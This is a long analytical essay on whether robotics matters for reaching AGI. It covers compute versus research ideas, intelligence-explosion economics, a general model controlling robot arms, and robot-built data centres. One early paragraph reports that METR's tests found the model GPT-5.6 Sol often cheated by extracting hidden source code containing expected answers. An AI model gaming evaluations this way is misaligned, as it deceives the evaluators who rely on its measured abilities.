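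Recent measurements are harder to reconcile with the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. If time horizons grow in proportion to computing, the growth of computing should have sped up just as much, from fivefold a year to about 35-fold. Instead, growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year.

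Some of the acceleration comes from a change in METR's tasks, but on the older set the doubling time since 2024 was still only 109 days. A more likely explanation is the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model abilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Reasoning models use a lot of computing, but developers apparently got much faster progress by using their chips differently, which the model doesn't predict.

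The difference between the two trends outweighs the effect of faster chips. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is roughly five doublings longer. Models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and in mid-2028 if it doubled every 196 days. Those dates are about 17 months apart, while doubling the rate of chip progress brought a much more distant milestone forward by 14 months.

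The newest measurements are too uncertain to show which trend is continuing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which would mean a doubling time of about 200 days since Opus 4.5. Excluding them gave 71 hours, which would mean a doubling time of under 60 days, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

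## Whether chips or ideas are the scarcer input

Reasoning models brought faster progress while growth in the supply of chips was slowing, so a good idea can sometimes do more than extra hardware. Faster chips would do little to bring AGI closer if AI research is mainly short of good ideas. They would help a great deal if researchers already have more ideas than they have the chips to test, and in that case AI research would lose little when a researcher left to work on robots.

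### What AI researchers thought

In 2009 most people trying to build general AI seem to have thought ideas were scarcer. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI, and asked how $100 billion a year for AGI research would change their forecasts. Most didn't expect the money to help much. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow research down, for example by turning scholars into administrators. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, assuming this funding moved forecasts by only a few years, although a typo led some participants to imagine $1 billion instead.

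A few participants thought robotics was the right path to AGI, and the rest thought it was probably unnecessary. The majority has been right about robots so far, since language models developed without them.

It looks mostly wrong about money. Capital spending on AI is now approaching ten times the imagined $100 billion, and it pays for the chips behind the best models. But $100 billion might well have achieved little in 2009, before anyone had invented the transformer. Several participants made a similar point about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded computing programme that relied on one approach and failed.

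AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later asked machine-learning researchers a more precise question: how much less progress would the field have made if it had received less of one input in the recent past? These are the median answers from the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Imagined change | Less progress (2016) | Less progress (2022) |
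|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as many researchers | 30% | 25% |

Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016. The figures add up to far more than 100%, which is reasonable if progress needs several inputs at once.

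The first row involves a bigger change than the last, because computing would have become four times as expensive, whereas the number of researchers would only have halved. If halving the number of researchers cuts progress by 25%, halving it twice would cut progress by about 44%, which is still less than the 60% for hardware. The same adjustment to the 2016 answers gives 51%, about level with hardware. The respondents therefore didn't think chips mattered overwhelmingly more than people, though they leaned further toward chips in 2022. Their answers about researchers are also close to the square-root rule used earlier to estimate how much robotics might delay AGI, under which halving the number of researchers cuts output by 29%.

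Nobody can test these estimates by rerunning a decade with more expensive chips, but the high ranking for hardware fits what Mertens and colleagues later found about the leading models. The higher figure for data in 2022 also looks well judged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

Companies' budgets also suggest that a 1% increase in chips would add more to research output than a 1% increase in staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If a company spends well, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount to research output. In that case, 1% more staff would raise output by about a third of 1%, and 1% more of everything else, presumably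 mostly computing, would raise it by about two-thirds of 1%.

### How much comes from better methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that training efficiency improves threefold a year for pre-training, and either 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for training as a whole. Epoch AI's best guess is also tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

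That range is wide enough to change the answer. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for 30% of the growth in effective compute if they doubled efficiency each year, but 59% if they raised it tenfold.

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing a model took, and models reach top scores on most benchmarks too quickly for researchers to measure a long trend. One influential estimate also depends on the assumption that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

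These figures also may not measure ideas at all. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

Better training data may explain much of the gap, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by comparing the gains from newer model designs with those from newer datasets. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while newer datasets draw on the whole internet and filter it much more cleverly. The newer data made a bigger difference than the newer designs, though Patel and Han thought it naive to conclude that work on the models had hardly mattered.

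*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The post suggests that, of this roughly 600-fold fall in cost, cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. This breakdown is only a guess, by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models. On these figures, better learning algorithms explain about a quarter of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

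Better data can depend on chips. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing, but that 3% doesn't include the computing used to train the larger model.

Scale is another possible explanation. Suppose a transformer is 100 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in a small training run and 1,000 times as efficient in a large one. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and after that only bought more chips, the usual method of measurement would eventually show another tenfold improvement in algorithms, even without any new ideas.

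Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to two changes that help more at large scale. If they are right, slower growth in computing would also slow measured algorithmic progress. It would make the best ideas harder to recognise too, because a method that works very well in a large model can look unremarkable in a small one.

This is still one set of experiments, and Epoch AI objects that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

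### Can researchers replace chips?

A shortage of chips matters less if researchers can work around it, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Let K be the computing available for research and L the amount of research labour, with both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weight, research output F is

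F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. At σ = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Suppose a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and output rises only to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

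| Research labour (chips fixed at 1) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | just under 2 |

With σ = 0.5, no increase in researchers alone or computing alone could double output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computing per employee. The four companies did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

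Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. Testing whether a method works in a leading model may require an experiment almost as big as that model. Computing got cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't use extra researchers instead. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

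The same data make chips and researchers look like good substitutes if experiments can stay small as models grow, but like complements, each of little use without the other, if experiments have to grow too.

The data are also poor. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and none includes a direct measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong, the second one badly, because it effectively assumes that the number of full-sized experiments a company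 could run never changed.

A more direct test is to let an AI do the research and vary how long it thinks. In *TasteVal* (2026), Opus 5.0 made better use of its experimental computing when it reasoned for longer. The set-up with the most reasoning was 1.38 times as efficient as the model at its ordinary maximum setting, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost was also 53% higher. Longer reasoning can probably replace some chips, but it may not be worth the cost.

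Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams extra people or extra computing and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### When AI does the research

Which input is scarcer could change once AI does most of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies currently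 employ.

That roughly matches the bottom row of the table, where a thousand times as much labour would raise research output 266-fold if σ were 2, but wouldn't quite double it if σ were 0.5.

If σ is 0.5, extra chips would also become more valuable. When labour and computing both equal 1, doubling computing raises output by a third. If labour rises to 1,000, the same doubling almost doubles output. Even if ideas and chips are equally scarce today, chips could therefore become the main limit within a few years. By then, a human researcher who left for robotics would barely change when AGI arrives.

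AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company has to divide its chips between running these systems and running the experiments they propose. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The case for progress through software alone

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI progress might speed up enormously without any more chips. Better methods would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which would then find still better methods. But good ideas get harder to find, which works against this speedup.

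The balance depends on the returns to research, written r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed that high after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks.

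Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. Measured as continuous growth rates, efficiency improves by 0.92 a year and research staff grows by 0.86, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough. AI must also learn to do new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up progress, but Tadepalli finds this condition easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

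The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves. In the same calculation, Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year makes r about 2.7, and the low end of its range, twofold, makes it 0.8. But these figures are for training, and the computing needed to run AI researchers matters most here. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold a year, which would make r about 1.3.

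None of these calculations shows that software could keep improving without more experiments. Developers made their past discoveries while their computing was growing rapidly, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce explosive progress only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

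Supporters can reply that AI researchers would learn to do without large experiments. Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better researchers might make such predictions more reliable. But even if AI researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a thousand times smaller, they would eventually use up the available computing power by running more of them. They would have to keep shrinking their experiments, and ideas that help only at large scale would be the hardest to test this way.

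The loop in which better AI models speed up AI research doesn't seem strong enough to sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for it to do so, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model abilities would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Automatic checks get around this in mathematics and programming, but progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It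 concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If data about the physical world became the main shortage, robots could help by collecting more, provided that general models can learn from it.

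## Whether general models learn from robots or robots from general models

Robots can relieve a shortage of data only if general models learn something useful from robot recordings. If they do, training on robot data should make a model better at unrelated work such as mathematics or programming, and a developer with many robots should have an advantage in general AI. If robotics is mainly an application of general AI, robots should improve whenever a better general model comes out, even without better arms or new robot data.

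Both predictions could be true. The second got an unusually good test in autumn 2026, after OpenAI released its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recalls that OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra using a computer and building 3D models, including one of a car's transmission. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, Astra had painted a good likeness of the bridge. Within weeks, roboticists had published more than a dozen studies of the model.

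### How a language model moves an arm

Astra chooses where the gripper should go, and a conventional controller moves it there. Cameras on the robot or beside it photograph the scene, and software sends the pictures to Astra with the instruction and the gripper's current position. Astra outputs a target, such as 30 cm forward and 30 cm up with the fingers open. The controller works out how far each joint has to turn and runs the motors. The software then takes new pictures, which Astra uses to choose the next target.

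The controller's part is ordinary geometry. Imagine a flat arm with two segments, each 30 cm long. If the first segment makes an angle a with the horizontal and the elbow bends by an angle b, the hand is at

x = 30 cos a + 30 cos(a + b)

y = 30 sin a + 30 sin(a + b)

Squaring both equations and adding them gives x² + y² = 1,800 + 1,800 cos b. For the target above, x and y are both 30, so x² + y² is 1,800, cos b is 0 and the elbow has to bend by 90 degrees. The first segment can then lie flat while the second points straight up. Real arms have six or seven joints and need longer equations, but engineers could solve those long before language models existed.

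Astra does much worse without this help. In one of the largest studies, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a team from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners tested Astra on 100 simulated household activities. It succeeded 1% of the time when it had to choose the joint angles and 37% when it could choose positions for the grippers. Astra is much better at deciding where a gripper should go than at working out the joint angles that will get it there.

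It also has to see what it is doing. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes experiments at the data company Toloka with a two-armed robot. In the harder test, the robot had to pick one of three objects by name and put it in the correct one of two containers. When Astra wrote a conventional control program in advance, the robot succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes. The program failed on odd shapes it wasn't written to handle, such as clamps. When Astra looked at the pictures and chose each movement as it went along, the robot succeeded in 90%. When Astra instead read a text description of the scene and picked from a menu of ready-made movements, the robot succeeded only 25% of the time, even on an easier test with one object and one container.

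### Astra against specialised robot models

The SenseTime team compared Astra on 12 simulated tests with the best published results from two kinds of robot model: vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers train on robot demonstrations, and models that start from a system that has learned to predict video. The table gives success rates for six of the tests. For the last column, the team let Astra take ten times as many steps as the test normally allows.

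| Simulated test | Best specialised model | Astra, normal limit | Astra, ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO (moving household objects) | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| RoboLab (120 varied tabletop tasks) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| RoboDojo (42 tasks, some needing precision or memory) | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| DexJoCo (tasks for robot hands) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Bench2Dex (two-handed tasks) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
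| BEHAVIOR (100 household activities) | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tried |

The last column makes Astra look better than it should, because only the specialised models had to keep to the normal limit. At that limit, Astra matched them on RoboDojo and Bench2Dex but did not beat them. Some results also rest on few trials, with three per task on Bench2Dex, and simulated time stopped while Astra was thinking.

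On most of the tests, Astra could study the demonstrations that specialised models learn from. It wrote notes and small programs to use during the test, but its weights did not change. RoboLab had no demonstrations, so it is the best evidence of what Astra could do with its general training alone. Astra beat the strongest specialised model there by 14 percentage points and scored double the 28% of π0.5, a well-known VLA from Physical Intelligence.

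Specialised models can still be useful. On RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded 7% of the time by itself, and did no better when Astra set the goals and left the movements entirely to it. But when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra checked them four at a time before the robot carried them out, the pair succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 16% for Astra alone in a similar set-up. With notes from the demonstrations as well, they reached 54%.

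*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which π0.5 supplied 86% of the robot's steps and Astra supplied or corrected the other 14%. A general model can evidently make a mediocre robot policy perform much better by intervening only occasionally.

Even the specialised models are partly products of general AI. π0.5 began as a model that had learned from images and text, and the best specialised model on RoboLab is of the kind that learns from video first. So when Astra beats them, the result favours general training, but the specialised models have had some of that training too.

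### Robots improved when the models did

If robotics is an application of general AI, robot scores should jump when new general models arrive. In July 2026, two months before Astra came out, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several language models could control different kinds of robots. Newer models did better, but when the models had to direct an arm's detailed movements, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time.

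The company Playground ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating π0, an early vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's odds grew 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. By November, language models held the top two places. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the acceleration.

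Ember-0, a test on physical robots by the robot infrastructure company XDOF, supports the same point more directly. A two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each, and people review the attempts and mark bad grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an average success rate of 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 attempts, a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, a task no model had completed in 143 earlier attempts.

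The success rate doubled without a new kind of hand, which suggests that the robot's software was limiting it more than its body was, at least on these tasks.

General ability doesn't fully explain how well models control robots, however. The SenseTime team cites an earlier evaluation on RoboDojo in which Astra came first among the public entries while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. Astra's lead over those models in mathematics and programming was smaller. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported another wide gap. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, kept the notes and code it wrote, and then tried each task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of these 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

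Astra must be better than its rivals at something that matters a lot for robots. The obvious candidate is judging where things are in three dimensions, which would also explain the 3D models in OpenAI's launch videos. Training a model to use a computer may help too, because clicking a button and reaching for a cup both involve turning a picture into coordinates. If this guess is right, robots benefited from work that OpenAI did for office software.

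The models' skills in the humanoid test were also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano perfectly, did sums on an abacus and fitted parts onto a moving cart. But no model managed to load a dishwasher. In 90 attempts between them, they got five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

### Pens, plugs and a burnt egg

The SenseTime team also tried GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without any demonstrations. It moved rigid objects reliably, succeeding in 17 of 18 trials. With two arms, it put pens into a holder in both attempts, which took 11 and 14 minutes. It folded cloth less reliably, and the testers had no common standard for a good fold.

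Astra never managed to insert a plug into a socket, in 11 attempts on three different robots. That doesn't prove it can't, since a system with a true success rate of 24% would fail 11 times in a row about one time in 20. But the reasons for the failures look basic. One robot's cameras gave a poor view of the pins and the socket, and the limited reach of its joints made it hard to get a better one. On some attempts, the plug hit the socket and the robot's safety system stopped the arm, which ended the trial. On one of the longest attempts, Astra pushed until the plug barely moved, pulled back 2.2 millimetres and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion.

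A person plugging in a lamp works mostly by feel. If the pins catch on the edge of the socket, the hand gives way and shifts slightly before the person has thought about it. Engineers call this force control. Astra received images and positions, and on one robot it had to infer contact from how hard the joints were working. A controller set to reach a position will also keep pushing against an obstacle unless its force is limited. With one pair of robot hands, Astra had no direct measure of the load on the fingers. A finger joint stalled during repeated grasps and heated to 62°C, the limit Astra had set for itself.

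Better sensors wouldn't be enough, because Astra is far too slow to use them. On the humanoid, a typical request to the model took 25 seconds, but the loop that corrects a robot's movements has to run in tens of milliseconds. Astra spent about 90% of the time thinking, and it took well over an hour to pick up a plush toy and drop it. In a simulated apartment where time kept passing while it thought, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the egg had charred by the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later.

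Thinking also costs money, which the team estimates at about $1 per million tokens. At that rate, an average attempt at a RoboDojo task within the normal step limit cost about $12 and took 55 minutes of computing, for at most 76 seconds of movement. With ten times the steps, it cost about $39 and took more than three and a half hours. The worst task was packing tools into a toolbox. The average attempt took 15 hours and cost about $150, and none of the five attempts fully succeeded.

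Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics. It reacts too slowly to sudden changes, and it is too big to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. But developers can still use the general model outside the robot to write control programs, build simulated worlds or produce examples to train a small, fast model. Prices are also likely to fall. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each.

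So the high cost limits what robots can do with Astra today, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that robots are learning from general models. A stronger objection is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on robots.

### What OpenAI trained Astra on

If Astra learned to control robots from many robot recordings, its success would be partly due to robotics. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. OpenAI used some of the video only in the form of transcripts, captions or other descriptions.

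The summary doesn't mention robots. The official form has a box for data other than text, images, audio and video, where records of joint angles and motor commands would naturally go, and OpenAI left it unticked. The training data could still include robot data, because OpenAI could have written motor commands as text, and film of a robot at work is video. The company also obtained private text, images, audio and video from suppliers it didn't name, and had its own staff and vendors create data for "a wide variety of tasks". It certainly had robot recordings available from its own laboratory in San Francisco.

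Astra's behaviour gives some clues about whether it learned from robot data. When it had to put a flower in a vase, the stem blocked the camera on the arm holding it. Astra moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera could see the mouth of the vase, and then put the flower in. The SenseTime team points out that robot recordings rarely contain anything like this, because the people steering the robots watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera. Astra's trouble with joint angles also suggests that it wasn't trained on many records of them, though some robot datasets record gripper positions as well.

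These clues suggest that the skill came mainly from general training, but only OpenAI can say whether it did. If robot data did contribute, Astra would be a less clear example of general AI helping robots. It still wouldn't be evidence that robots had helped general AI, because nobody would know whether the data had made Astra any better at mathematics.

### What robot training does to a model's other abilities

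To find out whether general models learn from robots, researchers would have to train a model on robot data and then test it on something else. Google came close in March 2023 with PaLM-E, which Danny Driess and colleagues built by combining a language model with a vision model and training the result on pictures, text and robot tasks. Training on everything together made PaLM-E better at the robot tasks than training on those tasks alone, but it made the model worse at language. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of its performance at generating text, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only about 4%.

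Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so most of the damage may have come from the pictures. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because it suggests that a large model can learn a new skill without losing an old one. Today's leading models could probably learn from robot data without much harm, but that doesn't mean they would benefit.

A few months later Google produced RT-2, the first VLA, by training existing vision-language models on about 130,000 robot demonstrations. Williams explains that RT-2 learned to output the gripper's position and rotation as a sequence of numbers. Google kept ordinary web data in the training mixture, and RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects better as a result, so here too knowledge from the web helped the robot.

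Later VLAs showed that robot training can easily damage abilities a model already has. In 2025 the ChatVLA paper tested OpenVLA, another group's open model trained on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA scored zero on standard tests that ask questions about pictures, because it had learned to answer everything with a movement. It may still have had the knowledge, and the paper argued that a model could recover much of it through further training on pictures and text.

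Physical Intelligence ran into a related problem. Its VLAs have an extra network, the action expert, that turns the main model's understanding of a scene into smooth movements. The action expert starts untrained, and its early errors cause large, unhelpful corrections to the main model. Driess, by then at Physical Intelligence, and colleagues reported in 2025 that this slowed training and made it harder for the robot to use what the main model had learned from the web. They blocked those corrections and instead taught the main model about movement from a simpler version of the data, along with ordinary pictures and text. The company called this "knowledge insulation". The method suggests that the researchers did not expect robot data to improve the model's general knowledge.

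The company's other results also show transfer from general data to robots, or from one robot to another. When it trained π0.5 in 2025 to tidy unfamiliar homes, about 98% of the examples in the first stage came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and the web. π0.7, from April 2026, was also trained on robots' failed attempts and videos of people, and it can combine skills in ways its training did not show. This transfer is impressive, but Physical Intelligence wants to build better robots and judges its models by how well they control them.

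The best recent case for a benefit is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, introduced in 2025. It is a version of the general model Gemini with extra training in reasoning about physical space, such as pointing to an object or judging whether a task is finished. It led on tests of these abilities while remaining a capable general model. If an AI needs spatial reasoning to match people at, say, architecture, this sort of training brings cognitive AGI slightly closer. But much of the training consists of questions about pictures and video, which developers can produce without better robots. DeepMind also uses a separate VLA to move the robot, perhaps for speed, so the model that does the reasoning doesn't produce the motor commands.

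Astra's notes are another small test of how well lessons from robot tasks transfer. In a humanoid simulator, notes from demonstrations of the same tasks raised Astra's success rate from 71% to 91% on four of them. RoboDojo has eight open-ended tasks without demonstrations, so Astra relied on notes it had made while studying the other tasks. It succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts (15%), compared with 7 of 24 (29%) in a set-up without notes. These samples are too small to show that the notes did harm, and the two set-ups differed in other ways. But if lessons from one robot task barely help with the next, there is little reason to expect them to help with a legal brief. Reading notes is different from training, though, and training on a much wider variety of tasks might teach more general lessons.

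The small amount of robot data may be part of the problem. Physical Intelligence has trained VLAs on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, whereas Astra's training data included more than a million hours of video. Adding 50,000 hours of robot recordings would increase that total by 5% at most, so the recordings would have to be much more informative per hour than the video to make a noticeable difference. The amount of robot data could grow quickly if tens of thousands of humanoids began to record their work.

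A convincing experiment would train two copies of a large model in the same way, except that one would get robot recordings and the other ordinary video of people doing similar work. If the first did better at designing experiments or finding faults in software, that would show that robot data helps general AI. No developer appears to have published such a comparison at anything near Astra's scale. The experiment would be expensive, and a company that found a benefit would have good reason to keep it secret.

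Robotics can still contribute methods, as it did when OpenAI trained ChatGPT with techniques that researchers had tried on simulated robots. The student on LessWrong was also worried about a method, and the lack of transfer from robot data doesn't address that worry. But Astra makes the method less likely to come from robotics. When a general model can control a robot arm within a week of its release, a researcher who wants robots to keep learning has a good reason to start by making the general model keep learning.

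## Whether robots could enlarge the supply of computing in time

Robots could bring general AI sooner, even without teaching it anything, by building the chip factories, power stations and data centres that computing depends on. Developers would use the extra computing to train better AI. Better AI would control better robots, which could build even faster.

People and machines already do every step of this, so the loop needs no new science. People disagree about how long one cycle would take and whether AGI will arrive by other means before it finishes. The loop hasn't started yet. GPT-6 Astra failed 11 times to get a plug into a socket, so it won't be wiring data centres soon.

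### Altman's self-replicating data centres

Sam Altman would like OpenAI to start the loop, with AI controlling robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build more data centres. On 29 October 2026 he told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that self-replicating data centres were "within grasp", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. He also said that people talk a lot about AI doing AI research but very little about this.

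Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labour, were delaying data centres. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would end the shortage "over a long period of time".

His reply is reasonable about parts, but it makes the loop longer. If turbines are scarce, the robots have to build a turbine factory before they can build a power station. Robots also can't do much about permits, because a planning office takes the same time to approve a site whether robots or people will build it.

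Collison also asked why high prices for memory and chips hadn't led to more supply. Altman said memory makers are careful because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Robots could reduce this problem by making factories cheaper, but a company that fears a glut may still not build.

OpenAI disbanded its robotics team the month after the interview, so Altman's plan now seems to depend on general models learning to control the robots.

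### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought expects an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them, while other AI systems reorganised whole factories. Forethought guesses that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold.

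The first stage uses no new robots. A clever enough AI could increase the supply of computing by directing electricians, and robots would account only for what they added later.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can make more robots without human help. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would copy itself. Many of these machines would look nothing like people. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows.

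The speed of the second stage depends on how long robots would take to double their own number. Forethought estimates this in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

The first estimate treats American manufacturing as a single factory that makes more factories. In 2022 its output was worth about half as much as its buildings and machines, so it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. Automated factories could run all night, and better management might make them two to four times as productive. But new factories take time to build, and Forethought settles on a doubling time of about a year or less. The calculation treats all output as interchangeable, although a bakery, for example, can't switch to making gearboxes.

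The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much, because it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive in each. That work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it earns back its price in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months.

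However, that price holds only if the factory already exists. Robots multiplying at this rate would soon need new factories, and building one in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers its estimate to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and planners whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

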